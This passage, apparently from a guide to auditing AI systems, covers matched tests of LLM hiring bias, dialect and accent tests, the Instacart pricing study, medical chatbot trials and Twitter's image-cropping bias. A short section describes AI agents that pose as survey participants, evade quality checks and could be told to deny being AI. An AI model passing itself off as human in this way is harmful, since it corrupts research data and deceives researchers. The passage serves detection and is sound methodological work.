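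Signalling race through something other than a name also helps. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, left names out and added a line saying the candidate belonged to a college's alumni network. On some résumés the college was Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, and on others it was Georgetown or Emory, mostly white colleges of broadly similar standing in the same two cities. Several models favoured the candidates from the Black colleges.

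Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college can signal prestige or academic focus as well as race. To address this, they used a separate set of artificial texts to find patterns in each model's internal activity that distinguished Black from white candidates, and men from women. When they neutralised these patterns, the gap between colleges shrank too. This is decent evidence that the models were reacting to race or to something closely tied to it. It doesn't fully answer the objection, because names that signal race may also signal class, and the patterns could reflect both. The method also requires the model's weights, so outsiders can use it only on models that anyone can download.

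### Why hiring tests disagree

Gao and colleagues ran the largest of these tests, modelled on the experiment in which Kline and colleagues sent applications to large US companies. They created four matched pairs for each of 6,006 real adverts for entry-level jobs, making 24,024 pairs of Black and white names, and had each of 14 models judge them all. They told the model that it was a hiring manager, gave it the company, job title, location and date of the advert along with the candidate's details, and asked for a one-word answer, yes or no. The gap below is the pass rate for white names minus the rate for Black names.

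| Model (selected) | Overall pass rate | Gap, in percentage points | Pairs where only the white name passed | Pairs where only the Black name passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 91% | +2.12 | 953 | 443 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 42% | −3.01 | 1,460 | 2,183 |
| GPT-oss-120b (2025) | 13% | −0.16 | 1,382 | 1,421 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 78% | −0.14 | 871 | 904 |
| GLM-5.1 (2026) | 65% | −1.60 | 511 | 895 |

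GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white names. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. Most of the later models also favoured women. Gao and colleagues conclude that the direction of bias reversed between generations, and suggest that companies' efforts to train prejudice out of their models may have overcorrected at first. The evidence for the later models is strong, but the evidence for the earlier bias comes from a single model that passed 91% of applicants and so screened out very few.

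The prompt also left out most of what a real screening tool receives. It gave no job description, so a model had to guess what an "associate" at a given company does and which qualifications the job requires. It did not include the number of people the company could interview. The models had no room to reason before answering, and the researchers switched off private reasoning in models that normally use it.

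Karvonen and Marks found that adding details about the employer can widen the gaps between groups in a matched test. They gave models 111 real résumés from information technology with Black or white and male or female names. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias. With a simple prompt, the gaps were close to zero. They then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points. The gap for Mistral Small 24B, a smaller open model, rose from 2 points to 11. Across all the conditions, gaps reached 12 points, and every clear gap favoured Black over white candidates or women over men.

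Meta's description included phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds, which could have prompted the models to favour minorities. When Karvonen and Marks deleted those phrases, the gaps stayed about the same size. When the models had to reason in writing before deciding, the gap found with Meta's details disappeared, but it came back when the researchers added an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

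The two studies found bias in the same direction in recent models, but of different sizes. A strict standard could account for some of the difference. Suppose a Black name is worth two extra points on an internal 100-point scale. If 1% of applicants fall within two points below the pass mark, the name creates a gap of 1 percentage point in pass rates. If the pass mark moves to where 10% of applicants fall within that range, the gap becomes 10 percentage points, even though the name is still worth two points. Strictness can't be the whole explanation, because company details produced large gaps without any instruction to be strict. The warnings against bias, which Gao and colleagues did not use, may also have contributed. Neither study included full job descriptions, so neither gives a good estimate for a particular employer's tool.

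The results of earlier tests are just as mixed. Keita and colleagues review one study in which models favoured white over Hispanic applicants by an amount that varied across 820 prompt templates. In another study they review, a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés and rated women higher and Black men lower. A third, by Veldanda and colleagues, found no racial or gender bias, but Gao and colleagues object that its résumés also differed in education and experience, which makes the effect of race hard to isolate.

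If the tester can send probes through the employer's own website, the employer has already settled these choices, and the tester should leave them alone. Otherwise, it makes sense to vary the features that have changed results before:

- the job information, from a bare title to a full description with the employer's own text
- the standard, for example "pass anyone qualified" and "pass the best 10%"
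- the format, with and without written reasoning before the answer
- the wording of the instructions, using at least three versions that mean the same thing (in Karvonen and Marks's test, some combinations of model, context and warning produced gaps of up to 15 points)

Fifty base cases, two names, two levels of job information, two standards, two formats and three wordings make 50 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 2,400 probes. A tester can run these in a day through an API, but might need three days through a chat window. The tester should publish the gap for every combination, because gaps in opposite directions can cancel out in an average and an employer will use only one of the prompts.

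Auditors also need to break results down by job. *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds* (General, 2026) reports on a Stanford-led study of applicants who took assessments on the hiring platform pymetrics. About 29,000 more applications from Asian candidates would have advanced if the platform had selected them at the same rate as the most-selected group for each position. Earlier audits had missed large racial disparities because they looked at results in aggregate. The study compared real applicants rather than matched pairs, so it is stronger evidence of which groups were disadvantaged than of the cause.

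### Forced choices and the order of candidates

Researchers sometimes test a model by showing it two candidates and asking which is better. Chen and Xiao used this format to test how much the permitted answers affect the result. They paired each résumé containing a paragraph that hinted at an ethnic background with the same résumé without that paragraph, and showed every pair in both orders. One set of instructions forbade ties, another was neutral about them and a third encouraged them.

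When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models declared one in at least 94% of pairs. When ties were forbidden, the models mostly chose whichever candidate came first. They also preferred résumés with the extra paragraph, regardless of what it hinted at, and most favored those where the paragraph had no ethnic content. In these forced choices, the other candidates had an impact ratio of 0.39 compared with Anglo candidates, which looks like severe discrimination, but the disparity disappeared when ties were allowed.

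Forcing a choice between two candidates is part of the problem. Every extra win for one is a loss for the other, so small preferences produce low ratios. A 56 to 44 split between equal candidates gives a ratio of 0.79, just below the four-fifths threshold, and a 72 to 28 split gives 0.39. If the same model could declare ties and did so in 94 of 100 comparisons, at most six could show a preference.

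The order in which candidates are listed can distort the results even more. Suppose a model has no racial preference but picks the first of two equal candidates 80% of the time. If the tester's software always lists the white name first, white candidates win 80 contests in 100, and the ratio of Black to white wins is 0.25. Randomising the order removes this error on average. Showing each pair in both orders doubles the number of queries but is better, because if the model picks Emily in one order and Lakisha in the other, the tester can tell that its choice depended on position.

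Chen and Xiao tested fairly small open models, and larger ones may depend less on position. A forced choice is the right test for a tool that gives recruiters a ranked list, because the tool has to put somebody at the top. If it ranks equal candidates in the order it reads them, the ones it reads last are at a real disadvantage. A tester of that product should forbid ties and present the candidates in both orders to separate the effect of position from that of identity. For a tool that passes or rejects people one at a time, judging each résumé alone is more realistic. When Chen and Xiao scored candidates that way, ethnic background made a common difference of less than 0.13 points out of 100.

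### Repeats and records

Gao and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, to zero and treated each answer as fixed. But Keita and colleagues caution that a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical outputs. This matters for GPT-oss-120b, which gave different answers to the two résumés in 2,803 pairs (12% of the total) and favored each race almost equally often. It may have reacted to individual names in ways that cancelled out, or its answers may have been unstable. Testing it on pairs of identical résumés would distinguish these explanations. If a similar share of those pairs got different answers, names would explain little of the original disagreement.

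In Gao and colleagues' results, GPT-oss-120b passed 13% of applicants in the race test and 45% in the gender test, although the prompt was the same and the applicants were similar. The paper does not explain the difference. A setting may have changed between the two runs, but checking this would require a complete log.

For every probe, the log should contain:

- the exact version of the model, the date and time, and the access route
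- the full text of the instructions
- the temperature, the limit on length and whether the model could reason first
- the base case, the name and the position in which the name appeared
- the reply exactly as it arrived, including refusals and errors

Keita and colleagues stored every response unedited and recorded unclear salaries as missing rather than guessing. They were also unusually open about irregularities in their study, disclosing that 12,231 of the 28,673 usable salaries for one model in the senior role came from a later run on different equipment, and warning readers not to treat differences between models or roles as clean comparisons.

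### A shopping assistant and a missing verb

The same kind of matched test works for products that don't process résumés. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) tested whether Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, served people equally well when they wrote in different dialects of English.

Dialects are harder to match than names. Earlier researchers had used tweets in African American English paired with "translations" into standard American English by paid online workers. Harvey and colleagues found that the workers had also corrected punctuation, spelled out acronyms and removed emoticons, as instructed. They had often removed swear words too, although the instructions mostly told them to keep these. In over 10% of pairs, the original contained more swearing than its translation, so a model that responded worse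 to the originals might have been reacting to the swearing rather than to the dialect.

Harvey and colleagues started with questions that Amazon had published as examples of what shoppers ask its chatbot, Rufus. They used Multi-VALUE, a program that applies grammatical rules documented by linguists, to rewrite the questions in African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English. They then made each version progressively less formal by removing capital letters, then removing punctuation, then adding typing errors. This produced 720 prompts, 30 for each combination of dialect and formality. The researchers typed the prompts into the Amazon app by hand, using a new account and clearing the chat history each time. They graded an answer as wrong if it was inaccurate or, for questions about a particular product, if it did not point to the relevant text on the product's page.

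Rufus gave significantly more wrong answers to prompts in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to prompts in standard English. The researchers traced many of the errors to the omission of the verb "to be", which is common in African American and Singaporean English. When a question about a product contained the verb, as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus got 6 of 108 wrong (6%). When the verb was missing, as in "This jacket machine washable?", it got 25 of 36 wrong (69%), because it searched for other jackets instead of answering.

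Rufus probably processed the shorter question as a search phrase. If so, the fault also affects anyone who types in a hurry, but it most affects people whose dialect regularly omits the verb. The finding is useful because Amazon could fix the fault by training Rufus on a single grammatical pattern. A test that reported only an average error rate for each dialect would not have revealed that pattern.

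The rewriting program left many Chicano English prompts unchanged and altered some Appalachian ones so heavily that the researchers had to generate them again. Real speakers also may not write to a shopping assistant like Rufus the way the program assumes. Harvey and colleagues therefore describe their result as evidence of bias against text in a dialect, and say that only prompts written by people could show bias against the speakers. Dialect can also matter in more serious settings than shopping. Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026) describes a study in which language models associated different English dialects with different stereotypes, and raises the question of what this means as AI is used for more gatekeeping.

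### Accents in scored speech

Speech adds another signal that applicants can't easily remove. In *Accent bias*, Schlosser (2026) reports on a University of Washington study of how AI models score interviews and tests. Models from Google and OpenAI gave American and British speakers higher scores than Chinese and Nigerian speakers, even though everyone read the same script.

When speakers with different accents read the same script, differences in what they said can't explain a gap in their scores. But they still differ in pace, pitch, fluency and microphone, so a gap between a few Nigerian and a few British speakers could have causes other than accent. Whether lower scores for one accent are unfair also depends partly on the task. A test of spoken English may reasonably give marks for pronunciation, but an interview score meant to reflect the content of an answer should not change with the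 accent.

Using more speakers and a second collection of recordings reduces this risk. *VIBE* (2026), a test of accent bias in models that process audio, repeated its comparison with 24 speakers from another collection, who had different first languages and read different sentences. The models that were most biased on the first set tended to be most biased on the second, with a correlation of 0.76 between the two rankings. On the second set, the effect of accent on the models' answers also varied by task, and was largest when they gave advice and smallest when they reviewed job candidates.

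In *Visual Interference in Speech Evaluation*, Kim, Yoo and colleagues removed differences between voices by playing models the same recording of a native speaker with pictures of different people, in both English and Korean. Any change in the language rating therefore had to come from the face. The design gives a true matched pair, but it tests how models react to appearance, so it can't replace recordings of real accents.

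The scale used to grade a model's answers can also hide a difference. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) compared the help that speech models gave to people with different accents. Across 2,880 ratings of helpfulness from 1 to 5, accent had no significant overall effect, and a large share of the ratings were 3. In direct comparisons of two answers, however, those given to Eastern European speakers lost to those for every other accent. The format did not create differences everywhere, since 88% of the comparisons on respectfulness were ties. A tester who finds no gap on a coarse scale should also compare answers in pairs, with ties allowed and the order randomised, before reporting that the system treats everyone alike.

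## Running tests with human participants

Invented probes can't answer every question about an AI system. If a shopping service sets prices using each customer's history, the tester needs real accounts, because a simulated account has only the history the tester thought to give it. If a chatbot gives sound medical advice that people misread, the harm appears only when somebody acts on that advice.

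In a *volunteer audit*, people use the system and share what it showed them with the tester. In a *randomised study*, the tester randomly assigns people to use the system or go without it, then compares how well the two groups do. Open searches for failures differ from both because members of the public decide what to try.

### One carton of eggs, five prices

Instacart is an American service that delivers groceries from local shops. In September 2025, Consumer Reports (a magazine publisher and testing organisation) and two advocacy groups, Groundwork Collaborative and More Perfect Union, tested whether Instacart showed different customers different prices. Groundwork Collaborative reported the results in *Same Cart, Different Price* (2025).

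Grocery prices vary between shops and change over time, so the organisers had the volunteers in each test shop at the same store at the same time. Volunteers joined hour-long video calls, each devoted to one Target or Safeway store. The organisers helped them open an account if they had none, select the store, and add the same 18 to 20 products to their baskets for collection. The volunteers sent in screenshots of the prices and answered questions about themselves, but bought nothing. In a fifth test, people shopped on their phones in a conference room about a mile from the store. Their results were similar to those of the other tests, so it is unlikely that the shoppers' own locations explained the price differences.

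The researchers could use data from only 193 (44%) of the 437 people who submitted it. Some volunteers had photographed only part of the basket. Others had picked the wrong size of cereal box or a Target in the wrong city.

About 74% of the items appeared at more than one price. For those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest. A dozen eggs at one Safeway in Washington cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the person. The differences partly cancelled out across a basket, so totals varied less, by about 7% on average. In Seattle, the same basket cost some people $114.34 and others $123.93.

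The best evidence that the price differences were deliberate is that shoppers fell into groups. At the Target in Saint Paul, nearly every shopper belonged to one of seven groups whose members saw identical prices for every item. Mistakes in the screenshots would have produced scattered differences.

Groundwork Collaborative also estimated that the variation could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year, which is 7% of the $17,424 that Instacart says such a family spends. This estimate is probably too high for most families, since the 7% appears to be the gap between the cheapest and most expensive baskets. A family would pay $1,200 more only if it always got the highest prices and was compared with one that always got the lowest. Repeating the test with the same shoppers would show whether any of them stay in the group with the highest prices.

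### Why it doesn't settle the question of discrimination

Two accurate screenshots showing different prices for the same eggs at the same moment prove that prices vary, even if the shoppers are not typical. It is much harder to find out whether Instacart charged some groups more. The researchers compared prices by age, race, gender, income and use of Instacart, and found only small, statistically insignificant differences.

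They could easily have missed a modest gap. If 40 of the 193 shoppers were Black and basket totals typically differed from the store's average by 2.5%, chance alone could produce a racial gap of nearly 0.9% in either direction. A real gap of that size might well go unnoticed, though it would cost a family of four about $150 a year.

The design also removed some of the ways a system might discriminate. Everyone selected the same store for collection, or gave its address as their own, so a system that charged more in poor neighbourhoods would have had little information about where participants lived. Volunteers who opened accounts for the test had no shopping history, and the researchers didn't ask about history at the three Safeway stores. These choices made sense for testing whether prices vary at all, but they make the null result on demographics less informative.

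A significant gap would not have proved discrimination either, since Black and white shoppers may differ in other ways, such as how often they use the app.

Instacart said that it assigned customers to price tests at random, without using personal or demographic data, that most customers saw the standard price, and that only 10 retailers took part. It acknowledged that brands advertising on the platform may use behavioural data to choose discounts. Random assignment would explain why the study found no demographic pattern, but so would a bias too small for it to detect.

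Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart and did not set the prices shown there. Instacart then acknowledged that it had been copying Target's public prices, adding a charge, and testing how large that charge should be.

The groups published their findings on 9 December 2025, and on 22 December Instacart ended all price tests on its platform. Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025) reports that Instacart had sold the testing service to retailers since 2023 and declined to say how many customers the tests had affected. Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* describes the political response, which included a Senate bill against individualised pricing and a reported investigation by the Federal Trade Commission. In January 2026 New York's attorney general asked Instacart for its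 agreements with 14 retailers and brands.

Instacart still lets retailers and brands test promotions, which could include showing people different discounts on the same item. At one Safeway, the volunteers had all seen ketchup on sale for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price ranged from $5.29 to $5.59, so the same deal looked better to some of them than to others.

### Collecting data through a browser extension

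Software can collect data more reliably than screenshots, which depend on volunteers following instructions for an hour. *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* (Juneja, Bhuiyan and Mitra, 2023) tested whether YouTube was keeping its promise to limit false claims about the 2020 US election. Its 99 volunteers installed a browser extension and left it on for nine days.

Each day the extension opened YouTube in two windows, one logged in to the volunteer's account and one in incognito mode, where YouTube does not personalise results. It ran the same searches in both, for 88 phrases in all, and followed chains of recommended videos from 45 starting points. Each volunteer's logged-in results could therefore be compared with their own incognito results, much as in a matched pair.

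YouTube's search results hardly differed between the windows, but its recommended videos differed a lot. The search results mostly debunked the false claims, while people who watched videos supporting those claims were led to a small number of similar videos. A tester with a new account would therefore have got an accurate picture of YouTube's search but a poor one of its recommendations.

The extension played conspiracy videos through participants' own YouTube accounts, which could have changed their later recommendations. Juneja and colleagues therefore had it delete, between stages and at the end, the history it had created. It also ran in the background, left email addresses out of the saved pages and stopped working when the study ended.

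Recording what people do on their own is more realistic but harder to control. *More than Decision Support* (2026) asked patients to submit links to or screenshots of their medical conversations with chatbots. Patients also gave their main reason for seeking the chatbot's advice and described how it had affected them emotionally. They chose what to send, so the conversations they found most embarrassing may be missing.

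Such conversations are also hard to make anonymous. Deleting the account name does little to protect a patient who has told the chatbot where she works and what is wrong with her son. She can consent to sharing her own details, but her son may not know that his have been shared. Testers should collect as little as they can. A price test needs only the product, price, store and time, and a browser extension can extract these on the volunteer's computer without sending the whole page. Volunteers who share conversations should be able to read and edit the text before it leaves their computer, and the tester should set a date for deleting the originals.

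### When people use the answers badly

A volunteer audit can show that a chatbot gave someone good advice, but not whether the advice helped. To find out, Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a randomised study with 1,298 adults in the UK (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 2026).

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a terrible headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain each one. Participants imagined being the patient, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered.

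The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Each group produced 600 answers. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models, and then had another model play the patient.

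| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real people using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right action about as often as the chatbot users, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the chatbot users named one, for example, about 47% of the control group would have. The control group was needed to show that people did no better with the models than with a search engine. Without it, the study would have shown only that people got less out of the models than they could have.

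Conversation logs show where the information was lost. GPT-4o named a relevant condition 95% of the time when it read the whole scenario, but only 66% of the time in conversation with a participant. Some participants then left the correct suggestion out of their final answer. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's opening message left out necessary information. The models also made mistakes. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

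The simulated patients were a poor substitute for real ones. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right action either every time or never, whereas real people varied. Their success at naming conditions in a scenario also did not predict how well real people would do. Testers can use simulated users to find software faults cheaply, but shouldn't use them to estimate how often people will make mistakes.

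The choice of action probably matters more to a patient than the name of the condition, and the gap there was only about 12 percentage points. The larger gap in naming conditions, 95% against 34%, gets most of the attention, but scoring may account for some of it. An answer counted as correct if it named any relevant condition, which favours long lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. They were also acting out somebody else's illness for a small fee, and people with real symptoms may try harder or panic.

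The same design can test for discrimination. Suppose a chatbot raises the share of correct decisions from 40% to 55% among native English speakers, but only from 40% to 45% among non-native speakers. A test of the chatbot's answers alone could miss this gap if it comes from how the two groups phrase their questions.

### Later evidence on medical chatbots

The three models in the Oxford study date from 2024, and current models have far more medical knowledge. Bean and colleagues acknowledged that newer models would probably score higher on medical tests, but thought it unclear whether the people using them would benefit. OpenAI, Meta and Cohere, which made the three models, did not respond to requests for comment, according to the Tuoi Tre News article *AI no better than other methods for patients seeking medical advice*.

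Google has since run a much larger study with people describing their own symptoms. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app to five versions of a chatbot. One let the user lead the conversation. The other four interviewed the user before settling on a diagnosis, and their accuracy was on average about 28% higher. This supports the Oxford finding that people often don't volunteer the information the model needs, and suggests that developers can partly fix this by having the model ask for it.

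The study by Breda and colleagues is not a rebuttal, however, because they measured whether the correct diagnosis was among the chatbot's five suggestions, not what users understood or did next, and they had no comparison group without a chatbot. They could check accuracy only for the 1,228 people (9%) who reported a diagnosis from a clinician. The chatbot was more accurate than clinicians who read the same conversations, but those clinicians could not ask their own questions.

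In another Google study, *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), people who used a structured assistant were more likely to say they felt ready for a doctor's appointment than people who used a plain chatbot. The researchers surveyed them right after the conversation, so the result reflects their confidence rather than how the appointments went.

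*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that tests with ready-made cases skip the stage where patients have to put their problem into words. It cites work by Ramaswamy and colleagues on ChatGPT Health, in which a remark from family or friends playing down the symptoms shifted the advice in borderline cases, mostly towards less urgent care. A doctor writing a test case might leave out such remarks, which real patients will often include.

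The closest thing to a replication is a Chinese trial, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, in which 6,360 people used either the chatbot DeepSeek or a search engine. Participants made a first guess before using their tool, so the researchers could see whether the tool improved it. Huazhong University of Science and Technology, which sponsored the trial, completed it in July 2025, but the results do not seem to have been published.

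A control group without AI is also harder to arrange than it was in 2024. Search engines now often show an AI-written summary above the results, so testers have to tell participants explicitly not to use AI and check what they used.

### Recruiting people and keeping them

How a study recruits participants affects who takes part. Consumer Reports emailed members who had joined its earlier projects, and all the Instacart volunteers could handle a video call, a shopping app and screenshots at once. Juneja and colleagues needed people whose computers had the Chrome browser and at least 8 gigabytes of memory, which excluded anyone who watches YouTube only on a phone. Bean and colleagues used Prolific, a company that supplies paid participants for online studies, and set quotas so that each group resembled the UK population.

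Ethics committees approved both the YouTube and the Oxford studies. Consent forms should say what the tester will collect, who will see it, and how to withdraw. If software will act on a participant's account, the form also needs to say what it will do there. Testers don't have to tell participants the hypothesis, because people who hear that a chatbot may be biased against them might use it differently. It is usually enough to say that the study is about how people make decisions with online tools.

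Bean and colleagues paid participants £2.25 each, or only about £3,000 in total. Low pay can encourage people to rush, and one remedy is a bonus for correct answers. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), for example, paid participants about $12 an hour and raffled two $100 gift cards among those who answered correctly. However, such a bonus also rewards people who secretly ask a chatbot.

Some participants will drop out. This is called *attrition*, and it distorts results most when it is related to both the group and the result. Suppose a tester assigns 200 people to a chatbot and 200 to a control group, and 100 in each would answer correctly. If 40 people who would have answered wrongly get confused and give up on the chatbot, its score becomes 100 out of 160, or 62.5%, compared with 50% in the control group. The chatbot seems to help, although it only drove people away. Counting dropouts as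 wrong returns the chatbot's score to 50%, the same as the control group's. This is a useful check, though it may be too harsh.

In the Oxford study, 493 people started but did not finish. Most (392) left before seeing a chatbot, so they could not bias the comparison. The other 101 were spread fairly evenly across the groups, with 20 to 30 from each. The researchers also replaced 98 people because of a technical fault that affected only two of the chatbots. These replacements are less worrying than people giving up, since the fault probably had nothing to do with how well they would have answered.

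Pilot studies reduce such losses. The Oxford and YouTube teams each ran three pilots. Juneja and colleagues used theirs to compare recruitment channels, and dropped Reddit and Facebook because people recruited there were less likely to stay. Even so, of the 575 people who filled in the first form, 400 qualified, 99 took part and 94 finished.

### Weighting an unrepresentative sample

When a sample contains too few people from one group, the tester can give each of them more weight. For example, if 150 of the 200 people in a chatbot test are under 50, but only half of the chatbot's real users are, the tester can give more weight to each participant aged 50 or over.

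| | People in sample | Share of real users | Weight | Misled by the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 150 | 50% | 0.67 | 15 (10%) |
| 50 and over | 50 | 50% | 2 | 15 (30%) |

Without weights, the count of people the chatbot misled is 30 out of 200, or 15%, with 15 in each age group. Each group's weight is its share of real users divided by its share of the sample, which gives 50/75 = 0.67 for younger people and 50/25 = 2 for older people. The weighted count is 15 × 0.67 + 15 × 2 = 40 out of 200, or 20%.

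Weighting makes the estimate less precise because it now depends heavily on 50 people. A standard formula for the effective sample size divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. Here that gives 200² / 267 ≈ 150, so the 200 participants provide about as much information as 150 from a balanced sample.

Weighting also requires that the older people in the sample resemble those outside it. If the sample includes only older people who are comfortable with video calls, doubling their weight doubles the influence of an unusual group. The true rate for everyone over 50 might be 40%, and researchers could not discover this by weighting for age. A better check is to repeat part of the study with people recruited in another way. Breda and colleagues did this with 1,509 people from a general survey panel and found that the chatbot's accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 77.7%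 among Fitbit users.

### AI programs posing as participants

Researchers who run online studies now have to deal with AI programs posing as participants. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a program that filled in surveys by itself, gave answers as coherent as a person's and evaded standard quality checks. He concluded that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer comes from a human.

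Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that Westwood had overstated the threat and conflated different risks. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) covers a study that found AI agents were not yet widespread in survey data. Two of the study's authors worked for Prolific, which had an interest in the result, and a third had advised the company, as had one of Westwood's critics. An independent researcher nevertheless called the study rigorous, and said that coordinated fraud by humans was part of a broader problem.

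Even a modest number of fake participants can distort a result. Suppose a chatbot raises people's rate of correct answers from 40% to 50%. If a fifth of each group are programs that always answer correctly, the tester will measure 52% without the chatbot and 60% with it. Both groups look more capable than they are, and the measured benefit is 8 points instead of 10.

Checking the text of responses is the weakest defence against AI-written answers. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that detectors easily caught people who pasted in a chatbot's answer, but did little better than guessing against agents that had been given a consistent personality. *Generative Gap Filling* ran 456 comments through a commercial detector, which classified them all as human. This suggests that the comments were not pasted from a chatbot, but it is little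 evidence that none came from a well-built agent.

Watching how participants behave is a better way to detect AI use. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) recorded keystrokes, mouse movements and switches between browser tabs, and found that copying and pasting was a fairly reliable sign of AI use. Agents also often admitted to being AI when asked, and some refused to fill in surveys meant for people. Asking is easy, though a dishonest operator could presumably instruct an agent to deny it.

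*Generative Gap Filling* cites a study in which 98% of people on Prolific passed a video-based check, but only 17% of AI agents did. At those rates, if 50 of 1,000 participants were agents, the check would remove about 42 of them, along with 19 real people, and cut the agents' share from 5% to just under 1%.

No single check is likely to keep working. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026) found that different models struggle with different checks, which is a reason to combine several. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) used eighteen checks in one survey, including an entry test for suspicious network addresses and browsers, and two timing measures. For small studies, a live video call like those in the Instacart test is probably still harder to fake than any form.

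Checks can also exclude the people a discrimination test most needs. Someone who is blind may fail a video check, and someone who dictates their answers may fail a keystroke check. Testers should offer another way to take part, such as a phone call, and count how many people from each group the checks remove.

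## Asking the public to find and rank failures

The volunteers in the Instacart and YouTube tests followed instructions. Members of the public can also decide what to try, and they sometimes find failures that no tester thought to look for. But this kind of open search doesn't show how common a failure is.

When the public searches for failures, the share of attempts that succeed depends on how hard people try and which tricks they share, as it does when red-teamers try to extract television spoilers. That share is therefore almost useless for estimating how often ordinary users encounter failures. A low count of failures is just as hard to interpret, because people may have looked in the wrong places.

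### Users who notice bias by themselves

*Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) collects 15 cases in which people detected and investigated a system's harmful behaviour while using it normally. In one, an engineer noticed that Google Translate turned the Persian for "condolences" into "congratulations" when the message was for people of certain countries, such as Lebanon, and other users then tried more countries. Another is Sweeney's study of adverts, which began with a search for her own name.

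The best-known case began in September 2020 on Twitter (now X). Twitter cropped large pictures to make previews, using a model that predicted where people would look first. A white researcher posted a picture of himself beside a Black colleague, and the preview showed only him, even after he swapped the two sides. Another user put the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long picture, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. Somebody suggested that McConnell's red tie might be the cause, so a user swapped the ties, and the preview still showed McConnell. Others varied the background, the contrast and the number of people, and some tried cartoon characters and dogs.

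Swapping positions and ties is good experimental practice, but it tests only one pair of photographs. The model always crops the same picture the same way, so reposting it adds no new evidence. Even if the model scores McConnell's photograph just slightly higher, the preview will show McConnell every time.

The attention a complaint gets is also a poor guide to whether it is right. Shen and colleagues describe business owners who suspected the review site Yelp of hiding good reviews of firms that refused to buy advertising. Almost 700 lawsuits followed and failed for lack of evidence. On Booking.com, guests who gave a hotel the lowest mark for everything found that its score was still 2.5 out of 10. They were right but got little publicity, although the site later changed its scoring.

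### Twitter's follow-up test

Twitter tested the cropping model before launch. According to its post *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020), the company joined two faces at random, recorded which one the model favoured, and repeated this 200 times for each pair of groups. The company found no racial or gender bias. After the complaints, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, ran a similar test with 10,000 random pairs of celebrity photographs per comparison. An unbiased model would favour each group 50% of the time. The table combines their results with those in Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021).

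| Comparison | How often the model favoured the group named first |
|---|---|
| Women against men | 58% |
| White people against Black people | 54% |
| White women against Black women | 57% |
| White men against Black men | 52% |
| White women against Black men | 63.5% |

The users were right about the direction of the racial bias, but on average it was much smaller than the McConnell picture suggested. It was also small enough for the first test to miss, because chance alone can move the result of 200 trials about 7 percentage points either way. A test of that size would miss a true 4-point difference about four times in five.

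Yee and colleagues give a margin of error of about 1 point for their larger test, which is probably too narrow. They had only 213 photographs of white women, so each appeared about 47 times in every comparison. Their margin accounts for chance in how the software paired the photographs, but not for the possibility that another 213 photographs would produce a different result.

When the researchers scored each photograph in the larger test separately instead of joining two together, the preference among men switched to Black men, and the preference for white women shrank. Contrast may explain the bias, since most photographs had dark backgrounds, against which lighter skin stands out. This fits the result of one Twitter user, who had run 92 trials on a plain white background and found that the model favoured Black faces.

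Users also complained that the model cropped photographs to women's bodies, but the evidence for this was weaker. In 100 photographs of each sex, the model missed the head at most three times, usually because of something like a number on a sports shirt.

In May 2021 Twitter began showing photographs with standard aspect ratios in full. Yee and colleagues had argued that equal rates would not be enough, because the model would still determine how people appeared in their own posts.

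### Bias bounties

Bias bounties are modelled on the rewards that software companies pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. Twitter held the first one, on its cropping model, from 30 July to 6 August 2021 (Twitter, 2021). Anyone with a HackerOne account could enter, and Twitter shared the model and its code.

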